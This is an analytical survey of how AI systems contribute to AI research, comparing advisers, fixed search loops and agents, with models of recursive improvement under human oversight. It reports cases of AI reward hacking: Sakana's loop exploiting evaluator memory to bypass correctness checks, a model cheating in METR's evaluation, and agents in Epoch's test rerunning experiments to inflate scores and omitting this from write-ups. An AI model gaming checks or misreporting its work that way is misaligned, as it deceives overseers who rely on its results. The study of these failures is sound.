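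Later developments undercut one part of Drexler's picture. In his 2018 talk, he had doubted that it was coherent to train a system on everything in the world with one objective, and asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. Predicting the next fragment of text turned out to cover at least the first two. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) observed that once adequate performance takes some 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, starting from scratch for each task is extremely wasteful. Developers instead train one large foundation model on general data and adapt it to each task with much less training.

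Barnett thought that this meant the services model needed updating, but that its core still held. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, so the world was moving toward a unified system. Barnett replied that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with its copies to reach long-term goals, and was "just a bounded service". That reply is less convincing now that developers offer their leading models as agents.

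Drexler has also revised his view. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but he saw from language models that one general technology could fill many roles. He conceded that general agents may be easier to develop than he had thought, and judged that this weakened his argument about their complexity significantly but not decisively. He still sees no persuasive case that a single powerful agent is worth more than a well-organized set of narrower ones.

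In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes recursive improvement as a process that has already begun, with people playing a central part. His example is automatic differentiation. Researchers once worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting each kind of network. After software took over this work, many more people could build networks, and some of them built better tools. Researchers now combine such tools into automated workflows, and Drexler remarks that coordinating the tools is itself a task, which makes the overseer's job another candidate for automation.

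### Gwern's case for agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete non-agentic systems because agents are worth more to their users and because agency makes a system more intelligent.

The economic argument for agents is that people want outcomes and accept advice only when they can't have the outcome directly. A driver using a route planner, for example, would rather arrive without driving. A person who approves each step also slows the process, and the approval adds less as the AI improves. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. By his account, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human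 mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the removal of people in other fields. Chess also makes it unusually easy to remove people because every game ends with an undisputed result, whereas the value of a research direction may stay unclear for years.

His argument about intelligence is more original. Many of the choices involved in learning and computing are themselves actions, so a system that makes them well will learn more from the same resources. Gwern finds such choices at every level:

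- which parts of an input to concentrate on, and how long to keep computing
- which examples to train on, and how large each training step should be
- which new data to collect
- which hyperparameters and architecture to use
- which experiment to run in the outside world

A learning algorithm can need far fewer labeled examples if it chooses which ones to label. Suppose that every number on a line below some unknown threshold has one label and every number above it has another. Locating the threshold to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of a thousand labels if the examples are chosen at random, but about ten if each example is the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold.

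Gwern also points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its developers first trained it to predict human players' moves. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never occurred in the human games.

### Eight recipes and 24 runs

A small example shows how much adaptive choice can help in AI research. A laboratory has eight training recipes and can do 24 short trial runs. Each run gives a recipe's true score plus random noise with a standard deviation of one point. Unknown to the laboratory, recipe A is the best, B is one point worse, and the other six are five points worse than A.

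Under a fixed plan, it tests every recipe three times and picks the one with the highest average. The six poor recipes almost never win, so the outcome depends on whether A beats B. With n runs of each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n). For n = 3 this is 0.82, so the one-point gap is 1.22 standard deviations, and A has the higher average 89% of the time.

Under an adaptive plan, the laboratory tests every recipe once, then gives the top two eight more runs each, again using 24 runs in total. The top two are nearly always A and B, which now have nine runs each. The noise falls to 0.47, so the gap is 2.12 standard deviations wide and A wins about 98% of the time. The fixed plan would need 72 runs to do as well.

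But the result depends on how far apart the recipes score. If all seven rivals are just one point behind A, one run of each isn't enough to choose finalists reliably, and A itself is often eliminated.

| Chance of picking A | One close rival, six poor ones | Seven close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan: three runs each | 89% | 63% |
| Adaptive plan: one run each, then eight more for the top two | 98% | Below 59% |

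The adaptive plan and the midpoint rule for finding a threshold each take only a few lines of code, and neither pursues a goal in any interesting sense. The program that discovered the Lion optimizer was also adaptive, since it kept copying its better candidates. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore favors adaptive procedures over rigid ones, and people can often write an adaptive procedure in advance and run it as a fixed loop. His notion of action is broad enough to include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input, and almost every language model uses attention.

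An agent has an advantage when the useful next step lies outside the procedure. For example, the first results might be evidence that all eight recipes suffer from the same fault in the data, so that the best use of the remaining 16 runs is to investigate it. The adaptive plan above would keep comparing two bad recipes. A person reading the results could also notice the problem, so the advice arrangement beats the fixed loop here too, although the research has to wait for the person.

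### The "superset" proof

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and it then behaves as a tool. Where acting does not help, it performs equally well, and where acting helps, it can do better. In symbols, if T is the set of things a tool can do and A the set of things an agent can do, and T lies inside A, then

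max over A of V ≥ max over T of V

where V measures performance. The mathematics is correct, since adding options cannot lower the best available result. But the inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers have to work with the systems that training gives them.

Gwern states two assumptions meant to close this gap: the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act, and its horizon is long enough for it to benefit from exploring. In the example with seven close rivals, where these assumptions didn't hold, a perfect adaptive rule would have kept testing all the recipes, but it would have needed runs to recognize the situation, and there were only 24. If a training run is so expensive that a company can afford it only once, there may be no later runs that could benefit from exploration. Gwern acknowledges that the extra flexibility uses up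 data and can require much more computing in training, but he expects agents to win in the long run, as computers and datasets grow.

Letting an agent choose experiments also does not make it good at choosing them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents completed all the engineering for open research questions without help but made little progress toward answering them.

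Another limit of the proof, which Gwern does not list, is that it compares an agent with a tool on its own, and nobody proposes using a tool that way. A researcher with a chatbot can run any experiment that an agent could run, so set inclusion gives the agent no advantage over the pair, and the two options have to be compared on speed, cost and judgment instead. And if V measures only research results, it omits the harm an agent might do with its additional options, which was the reason for preferring a tool.

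### Where the intelligence comes from

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied differently to Gwern. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no purposes of its own. Barak proposed that pretrained language models can similarly add to their user's intelligence without having purposes of their own, and that the user may be a person or an AI agent.

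Barak argues that if intelligence grows with the amount of computing used in training, as experience with language models suggests, then most of that intelligence must come from whatever kind of training can absorb the most computing. Predicting existing text supplies trillions of small lessons, each with an immediate answer. A system that had to act and wait for a reward could never get through that many. In the discussion under the post, Barak said that 99.9% of the computing goes into the pretrained predictor, even for a chatbot. The training that turns the predictor into a chatbot or an agent is a light "adapter" on top.

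Barak accepted that agents are useful and that people would build them, and he did not predict that people would stay in the loop. He claimed that prediction and agency are separate components, and that many different agents could share the same predictor. A commenter replied, much as Tallinn had argued in 2011, that such a model is easy to turn into an agent and that competition encourages people to do so. This is compatible with Barak's claim, because a final stage of training that uses a small share of the computing may still determine what the whole system does.

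The 99.9% figure is now out of date. Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning to make models reason through long problems and use tools. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million processor-hours in one complete model pipeline, or 17% of the computing (excluding the generation of training data in advance). That is 170 times the share Barak gave for all the later stages together. The paper predicts further growth, because longer reasoning and longer sequences of actions increase the computing needed for each round of this training.

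Small-scale experiments suggest how pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to split a fixed training budget between the two. When the budget was small, nearly all of it had to go to pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak predictor. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning in a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32%. Leading models are many thousands of times larger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

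Barak's claim survives in a weaker form. Models still learn to predict first, but developers now add a large amount of further training. This trend supports Gwern's view, because developers are spending heavily on training in which a model tries things and learns from the result. He also anticipated that this training would come second, since his essay calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But a model that acted during training need not act afterward. A developer can train it by reward on thousands of mathematics and programming problems and then use it only to answer questions. The trend is therefore stronger evidence that acting during training helps to produce a capable system than that the finished system has to act.

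The trend fits the form of Drexler's model better than its safety claims. He always treated reinforcement learning as a way to develop services, and a model trained by reward can still be a fixed piece of software with a bounded job. But he expected safety to come from components that each do one narrow task. Developers now use rewards to train a single general model on many tasks, some of which require it to pursue a goal through a long series of actions. A laboratory that uses such a model only as an adviser takes away its ability to act, but may not remove the goal-directedness it acquired in training.

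## What have AI systems contributed to AI design so far, and how much did acting matter?

Some of the earliest AI-designed components in commercial use came from fixed loops, in which ordinary code carried out every action. Agents now do much of the research at the leading companies, but it is harder to tell how much of their contribution depends on being free to choose what to try.

### Searching without a language model

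In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one network to design others. A "controller" network wrote the description of an image classifier layer by layer, choosing, for example, how many filters each layer had and which layers to connect. Ordinary code then built the classifier, trained it and measured its accuracy on images it had not seen. That accuracy was the controller's reward, so high accuracy made the controller more likely to write similar descriptions. Up to 800 classifiers trained at once, on 800 processors. The best of the 12,800 designs had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard collection of small photographs, 0.09 percentage points better than the best earlier network of a similar kind.

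This small gain took a lot of computing, and it was unclear how much of it came from the controller. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested such methods against designs picked at random from the same sets of options that leading search methods used. On a language task, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 of DARTS, a leading method. On images it came close behind. People had already done much of the design work by choosing options built from components known to work, so many combinations gave a good network.

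Random search does worse when good candidates are rare. In the search that produced the Lion optimizer, Chen and colleagues gave random search four times as much computing as their evolving population of programs, but it still did clearly worse. Most short programs are useless as optimizers, so it helps to start from one that works and keep the changes that improve it.

Language models made the changes less random. A Google DeepMind team built FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024). FunSearch shows a language model a few of the best programs so far, the model writes a new one, and an evaluator runs and scores it. Its best-known result is on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512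 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. It did not design any AI, but the method can work on anything a program can score.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind soon applied the method to its own AI infrastructure. FunSearch rewrote one short function, but its successor AlphaEvolve can change whole files of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) calls the system a coding agent, although it is a fixed loop by the definitions used here.

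One of its tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and a small program called a kernel does this on the chip. The kernel cuts each matrix into tiles that fit into fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Google's engineers already had a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve improved the rule as follows:

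1. An engineer marks the code that the model may change and writes an evaluator, in this case a program that times the kernel on real chips.
2. The loop builds a prompt from earlier versions of the rule and their scores.
3. A Gemini model reads the prompt and proposes edits. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The loop applies the edits, and the evaluator times the new version on matrix shapes that came up in actual use.
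5. The loop stores the new version with its score and picks the examples for the next prompt, partly for their scores and partly for variety.

The researchers ran the search on half of the matrix shapes and used the other half to check that the winning rule worked on new ones. Google reported gains on four parts of its computing infrastructure.

| Task | Evaluator | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
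| Assigning jobs to machines in data centers | Simulation of past workloads | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Choosing tile sizes for Gemini's training | Running time on chips | Kernel 23% faster, total training time down 1% |
| Speeding up attention, a core operation in language models | Running time, with a check on the output | Kernel 32% faster |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Checks that the circuit still worked | Removed unnecessary bits |

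The chip result mattered less than it might seem, because the software that Google uses later in the design process found the same simplification independently. The training result illustrates a more general limit, which is that speeding up one step can't save more time than the step takes. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23). If this reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the total, which is the most that any faster kernel could have saved. But 1% of a $100 million training run is still $1 million, and the gain applies to every later run that uses the kernel.

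Gemini also helped train the next Gemini, an early case of AI improving its successors. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each round of improvement takes months.

More recent systems let the loop change more of the process. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists several. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch (2026), a short loop works on the training code of a small language model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues, coding agents modify their own code, and a loop keeps the versions that do better on programming tests. This raised the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 20% to 50%. The language model's weights stayed the same, so all the improvement came from the code around it. In AIDE², from the company Weco, an outer loop revises the tools and instructions of another loop that runs research experiments,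 and keeps the revisions that score better on separate benchmarks.

TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time*) also changes the model's weights. It trains the model on the results of each batch of attempts at a problem, so that the next attempts at that problem are better. It produced a kernel more than 15% faster than the best human version for an operation in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure. The engineers who had set the task called the result legitimate, but noted that it used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries and executed it better.

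### What an evaluator has to do

All of these systems need an evaluator cheap enough to run thousands of times. If each of the 20,000 or more short tests in the search for Lion had been a full training run costing, say, $10 million, the search would have cost at least $200 billion. So developers have to rely on small, short tests.

The score also has to be reliable, because a loop that keeps the highest score will also keep lucky ones. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point. A single run will on average show no gain, but the best of 20 runs will on average show a gain of about 1.9 points, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Running the winner again with a new random seed exposes the mistake, which is why good loops test finalists separately. For the same reason, a claimed improvement means little unless the number of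 attempts is also reported.

Errors in the evaluator itself are harder to deal with. A search can end up exploiting them even if no part of the system intends to cheat. If one candidate in 10,000 happens to exploit a bug that gives it a very high score, a search through 20,000 candidates has about an 86% chance of finding at least one, and the loop will then build on it.

This happened to the Japanese company Sakana AI in 2025. Its *AI CUDA Engineer* used language models in an evolutionary loop to write faster kernels, and the company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times for some operations. Outside programmers tried the code and found that one celebrated kernel was slower than the standard version. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had used memory in the evaluation code to avoid some of the correctness checks. The language models could not edit the evaluator as an agent might, but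 the evaluator had to run the programs they wrote, and a running program can interfere with whatever shares its memory. A fixed loop is therefore safe from tampering only if it also isolates the code it tests.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a similar problem with an agent. It was measuring the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

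### Agents with a fixed target

Agents now do better than skilled people at some AI research tasks that have a fixed target and a sound score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. But the comparison between models and with people is fair because they all start from the same code.

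Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

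Agents do less well when they have to manage a longer process. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* describes PostTrainBench, where an agent gets ten hours on one processor to turn a raw language model into a useful one. The agent chooses its own data and training methods. The agents could do the technical work, but not as well as people. FrontierML, a newer benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges, gives agents 12 hours and lets them develop their own experiments and ways of measuring progress. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026), all five models tested fell short of the target.

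### Inventing a method

Two evaluations from 2026 tested whether an agent could carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one of them, run by the research group Epoch AI. It was based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked agents that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a new technique of the same kind, then compared the gains. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 processor-hours for experiments, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

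By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains from repeated runs, the share fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part from earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both agents also made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's researchers could detect the reruns because they had the full record of the work. Someone who received only the write-up would have had to repeat the experiments, which would remove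 much of the benefit of delegating them.

Epoch then tested models with prior knowledge of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by partly reconstructing SDPO without mentioning it, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. An SDPO paper is about as good as written advice can get, because it describes the idea, the reasons for it and the results. Even with that knowledge, these agents could not fully reproduce the gain. SDPO's inventors did achieve it, so advice of this quality might be worth more to a skilled team than to an agent, at least for now.

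In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the research questions of two groups who had submitted papers to a leading AI conference but had not yet made them public. Each group then graded the agent's paper on its question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives differs in character from the data it learned from. For each question the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and full access to the web.

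The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the engineering and the literature reviews, and they noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents then tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their budget for model calls. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different outer loop, they saw nearly all the same failures.

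Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. They might also have preferred their own approach. But the faults they named were basic, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those tested, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with some of them.

The agents could also send drafts to other AI systems for review, including a copy of their own model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and its reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. But it listed serious and trivial faults side by side, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*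 (2026) also used this tool and concludes that it "cannot be trusted in isolation".

If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could run open-ended research as a fixed loop or train agents on the reviewer's scores. The reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues tested were right about two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right too, so the team could not tell whether its reviewers had this ability.

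Their agents did not hide or misrepresent experiments, unlike the agents in Epoch's test. The studies used different models, but also different tasks. Epoch's agents had to raise a number, while the others had to write a convincing paper and gave up attractive claims when their own tests contradicted them. Two studies are not enough to show that a numerical target encourages this kind of cheating, but the pattern fits what happened to METR and Sakana.

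### What the companies report

Most AI research by AI happens inside companies, which publish selected figures about it. The most quoted figure is the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The extra lines may come from longer programs, or from work that nobody would have thought worth doing before. People also have to review them, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

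In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the real figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

OpenAI's figures have similar problems. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026). The Rundown AI points out that this measures how long agents run, not how much useful research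 they produce. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and the success rates exclude cases where the outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI published further measures in November. The "outputs" it lists are lines of code changed, research experiments, and an index of what its models can do. Only the index measures whether the research produced better models, because a team could double its code and experiments without building one.

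*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the most thorough outside study so far, used an index of this kind. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one year.

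Other reasonable analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this reduction may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

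Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted evidence.

Anthropic's figures are smaller for measures closer to the finished model: 8 times the code, 4 times the output by researchers' own estimates, and about twice the rate of improvement. These figures cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12 times by the autumn. She argues that such a figure is compatible with METR's because progress depends on more than researchers' work.

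The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still make some of the most important decisions, setting the priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue. The progress that METR measured therefore came from people and agents working together, and METR's estimate does not separate the value of the agents' ideas from the value of letting them act.

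### The same model in different arrangements

Separating the two would take an experiment that tests one model as an adviser, in a fixed loop and as an agent, with the same AI design problems and budget each time. None of the evaluations above did this with a current model. The few partial comparisons have mixed results.

In one AlphaEvolve experiment, Novikov and colleagues switched off the part of the loop that builds on earlier results, so the language model received only the original program each time. The evaluator still scored every proposal. The results were clearly worse on two mathematical tasks, one of which was finding faster ways to multiply matrices. The model and the evaluator were unchanged, so the difference came from giving the model information about what had already worked. A person with a chatbot could pass on the same information, but much more slowly.

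An older benchmark from OpenAI, *MLE-bench* (2024), compared a loop with agents more directly. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people build models to make predictions from data. The researchers ran the language model GPT-4o in three outer loops and counted how often it did well enough for a medal. AIDE, the predecessor of AIDE², follows a human-written search procedure in which the model drafts complete programs and ordinary code decides which one to repair or improve next. The other two, OpenHands and MLAB, let the model choose its own actions.

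| Outer loop | Who decides the next step | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Written search procedure | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | The model | 4.4% |
| MLAB | The model | 0.8% |

The fixed procedure won, but the comparison slightly favored it. AIDE's developers had built it for this kind of competition, while OpenHands was a general tool. GPT-4o was also a poor agent by today's standards and often lost track of long tasks. A fixed procedure helps a model that plans badly, and the advantage may shrink or reverse once the model plans well. The large gap between the two agents shows that the code around the model can matter as much as the choice between a fixed procedure and an agent.

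In the simplest possible loop, the model makes several complete attempts. With AIDE, OpenAI's stronger model o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions on a single attempt, and in 34.1% when the researchers counted the best of eight. If every attempt at every competition had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would have produced a medal in about 77% of them. So the model kept failing the same competitions. Repeated attempts help with bad luck, but not much with problems the model doesn't know how to solve, which are where the freedom to investigate should be most useful.

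At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer stayed constant in the years when people copied suggestions from a chatbot into their editors. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. This is what one would expect if acting mattered a great deal. But the comparison is rough, because the models also became much more capable over the same period, and counting lines of code favors agents, since nobody has to type the code they write.

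Some of the abilities an agent needs, such as choosing the next step in a research project, could also be used to give advice. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

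Since Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, this result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A researcher would gain most from asking for advice when a session is going wrong, but the test does not measure whether people would recognize those moments or follow the advice.

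The evidence that candidates have to be run is much stronger than the evidence that the AI has to decide which ones to run. AlphaEvolve and similar systems improved real systems while controlled by a written procedure. Agents are more convenient and cover more kinds of work, including the debugging and data handling that take up most of a research project. But agents have so far chosen poorly on open questions, where the choice of next step matters most.

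### Advice that a proof can check

In a few cases, people can check a design without running it. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices and always finishes in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. A method that uses random choices had achieved this in the 1990s, but whether it could be done without them had remained an open question for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that, according to the three researchers, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

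The proof covers every possible network, which is more than an evaluator could have tested. Its validity doesn't depend on where the ideas came from or whether the model ran programs while looking for them, so a reader who distrusts the model entirely can still accept the result after checking the argument. This avoids the problems that Epoch found, because an inflated write-up doesn't make an invalid proof valid.

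Only part of AI design can be checked by proof. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969, and anyone can confirm it with algebra. Someone can also prove that a rewritten kernel computes the same function as the old one. But no proof shows that a new optimizer will train a better language model. Even the spanning tree proof establishes only how the number of steps grows with the size of the network. An older method may still be faster on every network that people use, and finding that out takes a test run.

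## How fast could improvement go with people in the loop?

People still set the goals of AI research and judge its results, and the time this takes limits the pace of research however fast the AI becomes. But each improvement in AI can also bring the next one sooner. The overall pace depends on which effect is stronger and on how much computing power the experiments need.

### The limit that people impose

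Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work 20 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 4, but the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 24 days, so it goes about 4.2 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of human work, so the speedup can't exceed 5x. If p is 0.95, the limit is 20x.

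Near the ceiling, handing over another task helps more than getting a faster AI. With p at 0.8, raising s from 20 to infinity lifts the speedup from 4.2 to 5. Keeping s at 20 and raising p to 0.95 lifts it to about 10. Anthropic sees its own bottleneck, human code review, as an example of Amdahl's law, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the test shows that the tool adds something to human review, but it doesn't show that the tool could replace human reviewers.

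Anthropic also estimates that setting the direction of research makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that part, the ceiling on the speedup would be at least 11-fold.

Amdahl's law assumes that every task is needed in a fixed proportion. In practice a laboratory that is short of people to choose experiments can run more of them and choose less carefully. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with a number σ that measures how easily one research task can make up for another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people concentrate on the rest, then even unlimited AI labor can raise research output by at most

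(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, no task can replace another, and automating 80% of the tasks gives the same ceiling of 5. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the ceiling is about 62. The 0.61 estimate comes from models of the wider economy, and nobody has measured σ well for AI research, so the simple formula may set the ceiling much too low.

### How improvement feeds on itself

The speedup formula treats the AI as fixed, but the research is meant to improve it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let R be all the research input so far, and let r be the number of times A doubles when R doubles once. In suitable units,

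A = R^r

To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, because the easier ideas go first. If AI does all the research, and works twice as fast once A has doubled, then the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

For r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, under the formula infinitely many would occur in less than two years, which only means that something outside the formula would have to stop the process. For r = 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. For r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. Economists call the case where r is above 1, with no growth in computing power or human staff, a software intelligence explosion.

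If human steps hold research speed fixed, nothing offsets the growing difficulty of making improvements. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the one before, so progress slows even when research is very productive. For r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long.

Most real arrangements fall between these extremes. The table combines the two formulas for r = 2. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months, that people keep a fixed share of the original work, and that the AI does the rest faster after each doubling.

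| Doubling of efficiency | AI does everything | AI does 95% | AI does 80% | People set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Third | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 17.0 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| Sixth | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 33.9 |
| All six | 18 | 22 | 35 | 101 |

A human share of 5% eventually stops the acceleration, but only after efficiency has risen more than tenfold, and it adds only four months to the time needed for a 64-fold improvement. Keeping people in the loop can therefore prevent a runaway process in the long run while still allowing a very large improvement first. At r = 1, by contrast, any fixed human share slows progress from the second doubling onward.

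The human share of the work may also shrink. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research input cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5. The estimate combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's test set, which may not resemble a laboratory's work. It also covers only what AI is able to do, and a company may still require people to approve every experiment, however capable the AI becomes.

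### What this means for advice, fixed loops and agents

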